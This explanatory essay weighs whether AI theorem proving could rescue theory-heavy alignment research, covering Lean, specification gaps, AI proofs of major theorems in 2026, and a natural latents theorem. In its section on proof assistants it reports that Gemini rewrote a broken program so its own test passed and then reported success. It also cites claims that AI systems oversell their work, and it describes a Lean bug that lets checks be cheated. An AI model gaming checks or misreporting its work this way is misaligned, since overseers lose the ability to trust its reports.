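# How AI-automated research could change the odds of theory-heavy alignment moonshots

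## Theory-heavy alignment research and the claim that AI will speed it up

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including in situations nobody has tested. Most of them work experimentally. They train a model, test its behaviour, change the training and test again. A smaller group uses mathematics to try to prove things about AI systems, or at least to define precisely what words such as "goal" and "safe" mean for a machine. Much of the mathematics they need does not exist yet. Since about 2023, some of them have argued that AI will help develop it by finding proofs far faster than people can. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made an early and sweeping version of this argument.

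Researchers disagree about how well the experimental approach has done so far. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that began as a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

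The case for theory rests less on that dispute than on a limit to what experiments can show. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can put a very capable AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the network, and judge how far the results carry over. Other sciences also make bad judgements, but they can recover from them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium that carried light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to drop it. With a powerful AI, the event that exposes the mistake could be a catastrophe. The right theorem would cover cases that are too dangerous to test.

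Formal verification, the most familiar route, means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification (a precise statement of what the system must or must not do). A successful proof would guarantee this in every case its assumptions cover, whereas testing checks only a sample of cases.

World modelling aims to describe formally how an environment behaves, so that people can derive what an AI's actions would cause. If this worked, people could reject a harmful plan before an AI carried it out. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) combine world modelling with verification, using a world model to check whether an AI meets a specification.

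Agent theory, often called agent foundations, is the mathematical study of agents, goals, abstraction and decisions. If it succeeded, researchers would have definitions good enough to establish what goal a trained system has and whether it would keep that goal as it grew more capable.

Programmes of these kinds are theory-heavy moonshots. They need major new theory and are unlikely to succeed, but success would greatly reduce the risk. The theory must also be usable by the time transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.

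### The tasks in a theory programme

Theoretical research involves several kinds of task, and AI is better suited to some than to others. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a stated theorem, has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. The table divides a research programme into six tasks and illustrates each with the same example, a DNA synthesis machine that must refuse dangerous orders.

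| Task | In the example | Crisp or fuzzy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing definitions | Deciding which sequences count as dangerous | Fuzzy |
| Stating conjectures | Proposing that no series of accepted orders can yield a dangerous sequence | Mostly fuzzy |
| Proving them | Deriving the proposition from the design of the machine's software | Crisp |
| Formalizing the proofs | Rewriting statement and proof in a language a computer can check | Crisp for the proof, fuzzy for the statement |
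| Connecting the result to real systems | Finding out whether the machine on the bench behaves like the one in the proof | Mostly fuzzy |
| Getting it used | Persuading manufacturers and governments to insist on it | Fuzzy |

Some fuzzy tasks are manageable. Nobody can write down a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people do it reliably, so AI developers can train a system on their answers. Fuzzy tasks are harder when human judgement is also systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks hard to supervise. Choosing definitions can easily be one of them. For example, every expert who reads a definition of "dangerous sequence" may accept it, even though it misses two harmless fragments that a customer can join into a dangerous sequence at home.

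Real research is also less orderly than the table suggests. Researchers often return to the definitions after a proof fails, and an engineer who tries to apply a theorem may discover that it concerns the wrong quantity. Faster work on the crisp tasks can therefore help with the fuzzy ones by exposing a bad definition sooner, though it cannot determine what a good definition would be.

### What a proof assistant checks

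A computer can check the crisp part of the work, which is an unusual advantage. A proof assistant is software that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, is the dominant one in AI work. A user writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem, and then a proof, usually as a series of short commands such as "use induction" or "simplify". Lean expands the commands into a complete derivation and passes it to a small program called the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check that they are correct.

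Because the kernel makes the final check on every proof, accidental bugs in the rest of the software do little damage. A faulty derivation fails the check, and it does not matter who found the proof or how. The kernel is also small enough that other programmers can write their own versions and compare the results. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the checker for Metamath, an older system, takes about 300 lines of Python.

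This division of labour attracts people who worry about overseeing AI. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) explains it using Fermat's Last Theorem, which is short to state but has a long proof that most mathematicians could not audit. Once the statement and proof are both in Lean, a person only needs to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem, and Lean's kernel checks the proof.

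That remaining job is easy to get wrong, even for a very small program. Suppose a programmer wants software that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies that for every input, the output must be in non-decreasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no number followed by a smaller one. The kernel would accept a one-line proof of this, even though the program is useless.

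*Week 9*, a set of course notes on Lean, gives the repair, a second condition alongside the first:

*for every list xs: sort(xs) is in non-decreasing order, and sort(xs) is a permutation of xs*

A permutation of a list contains the same elements, each the same number of times. A specification that required only "the same elements" would let a program turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3].

No proof assistant could have found the missing condition, because nothing in the file recorded that the programmer wanted the output to contain the original numbers. *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on verified programs, says that you can prove that a program satisfies a specification, but not that you have the right specification. It quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." As a partial remedy, the chapter suggests writing the specification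 in two different ways and proving the two versions equivalent, which catches slips but not a misunderstanding that went into both.

When an AI writes the proof, it can exploit the gap between the statement and its intended meaning, deliberately or not. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a January 2026 essay by formal methods practitioners, describes giving an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately broken sorting program and asking it to write a test. Gemini rewrote the program so that it worked, ran the test on the corrected version and reported a pass.

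Lean's developers class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, and recommend checking them with a tool called comparator. A person first writes the theorem statements in a trusted file and leaves the proofs blank. The AI then submits a file with the proofs filled in. Comparator checks that the statements and every definition they rely on match exactly, that the proofs use no unauthorised axioms, and that every kernel in use accepts the result. Its strictest setting uses several independently written kernels. This defeats most known ways of cheating the checker, but it doesn't protect against a person putting the wrong statement in the trusted file.

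AI could also write the statement to be proved. It is getting better at autoformalization, which means translating ordinary mathematics into a language that a proof assistant can check, and researchers have tried translating safety requirements in a similar way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that these translations tend to be well formed but wrong in meaning. A proof based on a mistranslated requirement would give false assurance.

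### The 2023 proposal and the forecast for 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro propose making this kind of checking the basis of AI safety. They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which software comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. Producing such software requires discovering an algorithm, writing a specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. AI would do nearly all of this at scale. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them make it complete. AI could write the code and the proof but never the proof checker. Secure hardware would refuse to run any program without a valid proof.

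The powerful systems in this plan would generally not be neural networks, which the two consider far too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would extract those algorithms into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described a toy demonstration in which his group trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically converted what it had learned into a Python program, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Binary addition is much simpler than what language models do, and a person already knew what the algorithm should look like.

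They were optimistic about AI because proofs are much easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, while the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to its length. Breaking a proof of length 2*n* into two independent parts of length *n* cuts the search from about 2^(2*n*) candidates to 2^*n* + 2^*n*. With *n* = 20, the number of candidates falls from about a trillion to about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at seeing where to split a problem, much as experienced programmers are.

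They also argued that no other path could guarantee safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so they reasoned that if a safety property has no proof, some way of violating it must exist, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. The argument holds for the formal description of a computer, but real chips can depart from that description. In the RowHammer attack, an intruder repeatedly reads the same rows of memory until bits flip in neighboring rows, which can make a program fail even if its proof is flawless.

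In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (August 2024) reported that many researchers in the area thought AI theorem proving at the level of a human PhD was likely about two years away, around 2026. They concluded that it made sense to prepare specifications and models for the coming tools, because a verified control system that takes a team a year to build by hand might take an AI an afternoon two years later.

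Later results supported the forecast. In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (November 2025) reported that AI's success rate at proving existing code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI had to write both the code and the proof, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. By May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a result well past the level of a typical PhD.

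Along with the forecast, Goldhaber and Omohundro sketched a hopeful scenario in which someone fine-tunes an open model in 2025 to generate verified software, the model spreads, and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear. They did not predict that this would happen. Still, the theorem provers came on schedule and the secure software did not follow, which suggests that the lack of proofs was only one obstacle.

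### The argument and its premises

Stripped of its details, the claim that AI will rescue theory-heavy alignment research runs as follows.

1. Missing theory is what holds these programmes back.
2. Much of the missing theory consists of statements and proofs that a computer can check.
3. AI is becoming very good at work that a computer can check.
4. So the theory may arrive before transformative AI does.

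Whether missing theory is the bottleneck depends on the programme. For ordinary software, the obstacle to formal verification has long been labour. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) attributes the rarity of formal verification in production systems to the expert effort each project required, and AI directly relieves that shortage. For systems that act on the physical world, the bottleneck may be missing facts that proof search cannot supply, such as what an unstudied strand of RNA does in the gut. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* objected that proposals to prove things about biological harm would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

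A critic who replied to Goldhaber and Omohundro had a similar doubt about one of their suggested projects, a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. The critic offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that by the end of 2026 either no one would have tried it or the attempt would have failed, whether in design, in manufacture or because someone picked the lock. A lock is a useful test because the mathematics is modest and almost all the difficulty is in building a physical object that matches the model.

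The objections to the premise that much of the theory is checkable are the most serious, because they concern tasks that come before any proof. Miranda is at the optimistic end and sees no reason in principle why even love could not be formalized, though he suspects that people cannot outsource knowing what they want. Another commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, who had worked on provable security in cryptography, recalled that the field took decades to settle definitions of concepts that seem much simpler than the ones AI safety needs. The critic with the lock, who had turned down co-authorship of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, challenged its supporters to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without also blocking legitimate research on preventing pandemics.

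Some of the doubters are enthusiastic about formal methods. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an essay from October 2025, distinguishes between a program that fails to match its specification and a specification that fails to match what the system's owner needed. Proof can rule out only the first failure. The essayist wants AI-written proofs for hardening critical software, but expects any formal specification of human morality to break under pressure from a capable optimizer. Hardening software seems a narrow ambition to many of the theory's supporters, but it is the part of the programme that AI plainly will speed up.

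Few people now dispute that AI is becoming very good at checkable work, but people still disagree about whether that skill carries over to work that nobody can check. Redwood Research's complaint that AI oversells its work on hard tasks is a reason to doubt it. The complaint is also relevant to any plan to have AI choose the definitions as well, since a plausible but mistaken definition could mislead the people who rely on it.

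The claim that AI will produce the theory in time assumes that AI becomes good enough to do so while the theory can still be used. Tegmark and Omohundro saw this difficulty in their own plan. Humans are the only species that can turn a fair part of their knowledge into explicit instructions, so an AI that could write out all its own knowledge as verifiable code might need to be at least as capable as a human in every area. Some researchers think it would already be too late by then. As an alternative, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed giving the job to a different AI with full access to the first one's network. The schedule would then depend on how quickly researchers learn to interpret the inside of a neural network.

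## AI proofs of major theorems in 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can do checkable theoretical work, and most of that evidence is less than a year old. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems set by specialists. OpenAI judged that at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It had also believed its answer to the second problem, but concluded that the answer was wrong after outside mathematicians examined the argument. By late November, Anthropic had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century statement about the distribution of prime numbers, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

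In 2026, AI systems formalized proofs that people had already found and also found new ones. A theory-heavy moonshot would need both kinds of work, but it has few proofs to formalize yet.

### Formalizing known proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after spending a year repairing a gap that a reviewer had found in an earlier version. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project to put the proof into Lean, which people expected to take years. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude completed the task in 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic reports that one researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally instructed the agents about priorities, such as which theorem to finish soon.

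The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded once they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had helped build. Prove2Me keeps a graph showing which theorem statements depend on which others. Agents use the graph to decide what to prove next, so many can work on different branches at once. Each statement also has a plain-language description, which helps agents find and reuse one another's results.

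The agents reviewed statements as well as proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the run, reports that other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones this way. On the fourth day, an agent found that a lemma another agent had expected to take a few days required Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. The agents also sometimes overestimated how long work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan had one to three weeks set aside for the rest of the proof of Mazur's theorem, a result about elliptic curves, and they finished it that evening.

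People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The agents wrote about 13 million lines and proved the 29,511 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. Lean accepted the proof with no gaps and no axioms beyond its three standard ones. The comparator tool confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and a second, independently written checker also accepted the proof.

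The list of axioms matters because Lean has had bugs. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes one. Lean can run compiled code instead of doing a computation in its kernel, and the two methods gave different answers about the same piece of text. That disagreement yields a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a first fix within about three hours and a second after five days. A proof that relies on compiled code in this way uses an extra axiom, so checking that it uses only the three standard axioms would expose it.

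Axiom Math, an AI company, took on a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In November 2024, a participant on the Lean community's forum thought it hopeless to ask people to formalize something so long and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI (Lean Zulip, 2024). According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents that finished the formalization in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. Huxiu, a Chinese trade publication, reported that Axiom divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks (*AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩*, 2026).

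The agents' work exposed mistakes in the published proof. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing hypotheses, but 34 were more serious. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the components of the classification. Huxiu traces it to a claim in John Walter's 1986 proof that fails for a particular group of matrices, PSL₂(49). The error had been in print for 40 years. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, to prove a new theorem that gets around the problem, and the classification still holds.

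Earlier projects of this kind took teams of specialists many years. Georges Gonthier's group spent about six years formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, an early step in the classification. The theorem's original proof is 255 pages long, so at that pace the group would have needed about 350 years for all 15,000 pages of the classification. Thomas Hales expected that formalizing his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, would take 20 person-years. His team finished in 2014, 11 years after they started. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors. Even if all of them had worked on all 24 days of the project, the total would be about two person-years.

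These comparisons slightly overstate AI's advantage, because both projects could draw on years of human work on Lean, and Claude adapted 106 files from earlier projects on Fermat's Last Theorem. Much of the new code is also too untidy for Mathlib to accept. The time saved is still enormous. Claude took 11 days to finish the task for which Buzzard holds a five-year grant. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard maintains that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

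### Finding new proofs

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. The problems ranged from the densest packing of spheres in high dimensions to the difficulty of a lattice problem related to cryptography. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 at the company's commercial rates. An early version of a model called Astra found the arguments. People used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalized each argument in Lean.

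The $2,000 does not include failed attempts. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledging that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on any of them. The article also reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge informally tested Claude Fable, a model that was already available, on the ten problems. With a generic prompt and no internet access, Fable solved five within a day. Some of these problems were apparently already within reach of existing models, but nobody had asked the models to solve them. The same could be true of well-posed problems in alignment theory.

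OpenAI published 372 more results on October 6, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each variable must receive one of *k* labels, and each constraint links two variables. The constraints are "unique" because, once one variable has its label, only one label for the other will do. If some labelling satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find one: try a label for one variable and follow the consequences. Khot's conjecture was that the problem becomes very hard when a few constraints must fail. In precise terms:

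*For every ε > 0 there is a k such that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles in which no labelling satisfies more than a fraction ε.*

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The conjecture had become central to computer science because it implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximations is infeasible for many practical optimization problems.

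Proofs of this type translate a problem known to be hard into the new kind of puzzle. They often replace each label with a long string of bits, then test whether a string is a proper encoding. The classic choice, the long code, lists the answer to every yes-or-no question about the label, which takes 2*ᵏ* bits for *k* possible labels. A noise test compares the answers to two nearly identical questions. Proper encodings must usually pass the test, a property called completeness. Soundness is the harder requirement that any string that passes often enough must reveal a label. No one had proved the conjecture with either the long code or a compressed version called the short code.

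OpenAI's proof uses a different code. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, described it in messages that her husband published in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*. She called the code completely new and bizarre, with a recursive construction and its own noise test. She also said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked Astra for clear statements of completeness and soundness, it had to assemble them from all over the text. She still suspects that a more natural code, based on half-spaces, would also work.

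The new code she describes is hard to class as either a counterexample or a new application of known techniques. Schneier's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* sorts AI's advances up to August into those two categories, which was a fair description of the summer's results. If AI can also invent the objects that a proof needs, it could help alignment theory with more than searching the existing literature for the right lemma.

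Formal checking also became faster. OpenAI's May disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in discrete geometry relied on a deep theorem from number theory. Another company soon formalized the step from that theorem to the disproof, but a complete version in Lean took until June 26. In October OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and had the proof in Lean the next day.

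More than one company has this ability. On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the permanent of a table of numbers, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute an *n* × *n* determinant grows only polynomially with *n*. For the permanent, Aaronson gives Anthropic's lower bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)) operations and OpenAI's as exp(Ω(log^(5/4) *n*)). Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, but they are still far below the roughly 2*ⁿ* operations that the best known method takes.

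### What made these problems suit AI

Mathematicians agreed on how to state each of these problems. Specialists had argued for two decades about whether the Unique Games Conjecture was true, but they knew what a proof would have to establish. Gasarch (2026) warns in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that the Lean version could still misstate the theorem, but mathematicians can usually check for that by comparing it with the agreed statement. Alignment theory has few statements that are as widely agreed on. AI has proved a theorem about natural latents, a concept from agent theory, but researchers do not agree on which theorems would make an advanced AI safe.

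The definitions were also mature. The most famous of the theorems, Fermat's Last Theorem, mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. Claude's agents had to formalize far more difficult concepts to prove it, but a bad definition of one of those concepts could only waste their time. It could not make Lean accept a false version of the final statement. A proof that a trained system will keep its goal would give much less assurance, because the difficult definitions, such as that of "goal", would be in the statement itself.

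Missing definitions have been an obstacle even within mathematics. *Accelerating mathematics*, an essay written when AI's successes were mostly short proofs, observes that the problems AI solved were always easy to state. Many concepts in modern research had not yet been defined in any proof assistant, and the essayist expected that adding just one of them, the automorphic representation, would be an extremely long project. The Fermat project has since formalized some of the surrounding theory, so AI can evidently transcribe difficult definitions from the literature, but alignment researchers often have no existing definition to transcribe.

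A large literature also helped with the proofs. Claude followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, and Axiom's project site gives a count of 715 papers and books. New proofs also depended on earlier work. One of OpenAI's ten results, on two-player quantum games, starts from a 2016 paper by Henry Yuen. He had shown that the chance of winning many games at once falls at least polynomially as the number of games grows, and Astra proved that it falls exponentially. Alignment theory can borrow from probability, logic and complexity theory, but its own literature is young and small, and much of it is informal essays. An AI would therefore have fewer half-finished proofs to complete.

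Of the four features, alignment theory fully shares only the checker. Lean checks a theorem about agents in the same way as a theorem about groups, once someone has stated it formally. Agent theory lacks most of the first three features. Verification of ordinary software comes closest to having all four, since programming languages have exact definitions and many useful properties are easy to state.

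### Proofs without understanding

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using their field. Terence Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many areas, but argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-produced verdicts of true or false could harm the discipline. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn it. AI companies were rushing to announce solutions, often before anyone had written them up properly or identified the new ideas.

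More than 7,000 people had signed the letter within a week, but some prominent mathematicians declined. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) denies that understanding is everyone's primary goal. He writes that some mathematicians, himself included, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, and that the letter seemed to imply this temperament was wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further and describes understanding as, in some sense, a luxury, since mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully understood.

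For some safety problems, Nguyen's attitude is reasonable. If Lean has checked a proof that the DNA synthesis machine never fills a dangerous series of orders, the manufacturer needs to understand the statement and its assumptions, but not the proof.

Buzzard had a similar experience with a counterexample in July 2026. He recalls in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on his Xena Project blog, that a colleague sent him a 12-page AI-written answer to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version. He had one four hours later, and he confirmed in less than five minutes that it had the right statement, used only standard concepts and had a valid proof. An AI that refuted a proposed definition of safety this quickly would save alignment researchers a lot of time, even if they didn't understand how it had found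 the refutation.

Agent theorists often need to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct. For example, a theorem might show that any agent meeting five conditions keeps its goal as it becomes more capable. A real neural network would probably meet those conditions only approximately, so researchers would want to know which ones the conclusion depends on most and what happens when one of them fails slightly. They would normally learn this by studying the proof. The proof of the theorem that extended Yuen's own work seemed easier to check than to understand. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have thought of the approach.

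When proofs take little effort to produce, researchers can partly get around this problem. They could ask an AI to prove the theorem again with only four conditions, or to find an agent that meets those four but still loses its goal. With enough of these answers, they could learn where the theorem holds even if they never read a proof. They would still have to think of the right questions and decide whether the formal agents resembled real ones.

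AI can also write explanations. Gasarch reports that his fellow blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable account of the Unique Games proof and received one. Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof* that universities give good explanations the kind of credit they have traditionally reserved for new proofs. But a readable explanation can be wrong, which matters in alignment because people might base decisions about powerful systems on one written by AI.

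In the same month, Buzzard gave Claude Fable and ChatGPT some classic papers on finite flat group schemes, objects he needed for his own work on Fermat's Last Theorem, and had them write an exposition together. He read it without noticing anything wrong and passed it to Logos, a team developing a formalization tool. The team told him that one of the claims was false and gave him an explicit counterexample. The two models had misdescribed a standard construction. Buzzard was impressed that the tool had proved the claim wrong rather than just failing to formalize the argument.

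The tool could find a counterexample because mathematicians have an exact definition of a finite flat group scheme. A false claim about what an AI system "wants" may have no such counterexample, and then nothing would catch a mistake that an expert misses.

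## A theorem about natural latents, proved with AI

The natural latent is one of the few concepts in agent theory with an exact definition. It comes from the natural abstraction programme, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth started and now pursues with David Lorell. In August 2026 Lorell published a theorem about natural latents that AI had helped him prove, a year after he and Wentworth published a proof that turned out to be wrong. The theorem is the clearest case so far of AI proving something that researchers working on an alignment moonshot wanted for their own research.

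### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's programme starts from the guess that very different minds learning about the same world may often end up with the same concepts, because the world makes some summaries more useful than others. If mathematicians could say exactly when this happens, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside an AI and use them to state what the AI should do. Good predictions don't guarantee shared concepts, since two models can predict exactly the same things while using completely different internal parts.

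In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give some reasons to think that concepts do converge. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the candidate meanings before they heard it. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise, and engineers can sometimes graft part of one network onto another. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee this kind of convergence.

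The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, X and Y, and make the same predictions about them. Each agent explains those predictions with a latent, a variable the agent does not observe directly. Each latent has to account for everything X and Y have in common. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whichever latent Bob uses.

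She can be sure of this exactly when her latent meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that once you know the latent, X gives you no more information about Y. For example, early rolls of a die with unknown bias help you predict later rolls only by helping you estimate the bias, so they are no help if you already know it. The second is redundancy, which means that you can recover the latent from X alone and also from Y alone. A bicycle's colour is redundant in this sense because any small patch of its frame in a photograph shows it.

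A natural latent meets both conditions. The paper's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it in any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives you no more information about the state of a distant one.

The guarantee holds because Bob's latent mediates between X and Y, so everything they share has to pass through it. Alice can recover her latent from either X or Y, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's latent must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use X itself or Y itself as his latent. If the guarantee holds, Alice's latent must be a function of his in both cases, which is the redundancy condition.

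### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Outside textbook examples, latents meet these conditions only approximately, so the theory uses two standard quantities from information theory to measure the errors, both in bits. The conditional entropy H(G|X) is the average uncertainty about G that remains once you know X. It is zero if X determines G, and one bit if G is still a fair coin toss. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|G) is the average amount by which learning X reduces your uncertainty about Y when you already know G. It is zero if G mediates perfectly.

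*Natural Latents: The Math*, the post that introduced the idea, used a weaker form of redundancy. It required only that, once you know X, Y gives no further information about the latent. Latents of this kind are called stochastic because they can include randomness of their own. Deterministic latents must meet the stricter condition that X determines the latent's value.

Suppose X and Y are strings of 20 random bits, with the first ten bits the same in both strings and the rest independent. The ten shared bits are a natural latent by either definition. Suppose Alice then tosses a coin in private and adds the result to her latent. X and Y are still independent given the latent, and Y still adds nothing to what X reveals about the latent, so it remains a stochastic natural latent. But Bob cannot work out the result of the coin toss, so Alice loses her guarantee.

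In this example, Alice can drop the coin toss. When the conditions hold only approximately, the randomness may be much harder to separate from the useful information, and Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know whether the two can always be separated. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, while deterministic ones give cleaner results. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post from July 2024, had shown that a deterministic natural latent is approximately unique. An earlier paper of theirs relied on stochastic latents, which, according to the blog version of *Natural Latents*, put an ugly and confusing caveat on everything in it.

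The theorem says that a deterministic latent always exists if a stochastic one does, and limits how much worse it can be:

*There is a number C such that, for all X and Y with finitely many values and for every latent Λ, some function G of X and Y satisfies*

*I(X;Y|G) + H(G|X) + H(G|Y) ≤ C × [ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y) ]*

Here Λ is any latent, with or without randomness of its own, and G is a summary determined entirely by X and Y. The first term on the left is G's mediation error, and the other two are its redundancy errors. The right-hand side adds up the same errors for Λ. For example, I(Λ;Y|X) is how much more you can learn about Λ from Y once you know X. The two sides use different symbols for redundancy, but the two measures are equal for a summary with no randomness of its own. The same constant C has to work for every X and Y, whether they are two coins or two photographs.

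### The proof that failed

On April 21, 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. They worked on the problem themselves for most of the next four months, and on August 22 they closed the bounty with their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"). They believed they had shown that the theorem holds with C = 9, and expected it to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward".

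The proof first replaced the latent with a randomly resampled version that met one of the redundancy conditions exactly, supposedly at a small cost in the other errors. It then adjusted this latent until no error could fall without another rising. Finally, it showed that any two values of the adjusted latent whose predictions overlapped made identical predictions, so they could be merged. Merging all such values left the latent with no randomness.

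Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen were about to try for the bounty when the proof appeared. They decided to study it instead and look for a better constant. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026).

The flaw was in an earlier result about resampling, which the first stage depended on. Its proof used an approximation that is accurate when the ratio of two probabilities is close to one, but applied it to probabilities that shrink towards zero while their ratio stays fixed. One can still be five times the other, however small they both get. Harwood and Gillen found a case where resampling multiplied the error by more than ten, and with Lorell's help they found others where the increase had no limit.

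Wentworth and Lorell had seen warning signs in similar numerical cases but put them down to rounding errors. One of the two people who found the flaw spent a full day looking for a bug in his own code before he began to doubt the proof. A proof assistant such as Lean would have rejected the faulty step, because it does not accept an approximation without a proof that its conditions hold. Informal proofs in a small field get few careful readers, so this check is worth more in agent theory than in a subject with thousands of specialists.

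The theorem still looked true. In January 2026, Harwood and Gillen reported that when X and Y each had two possible values, the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times as bad as the best stochastic one. When each had three possible values, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79.

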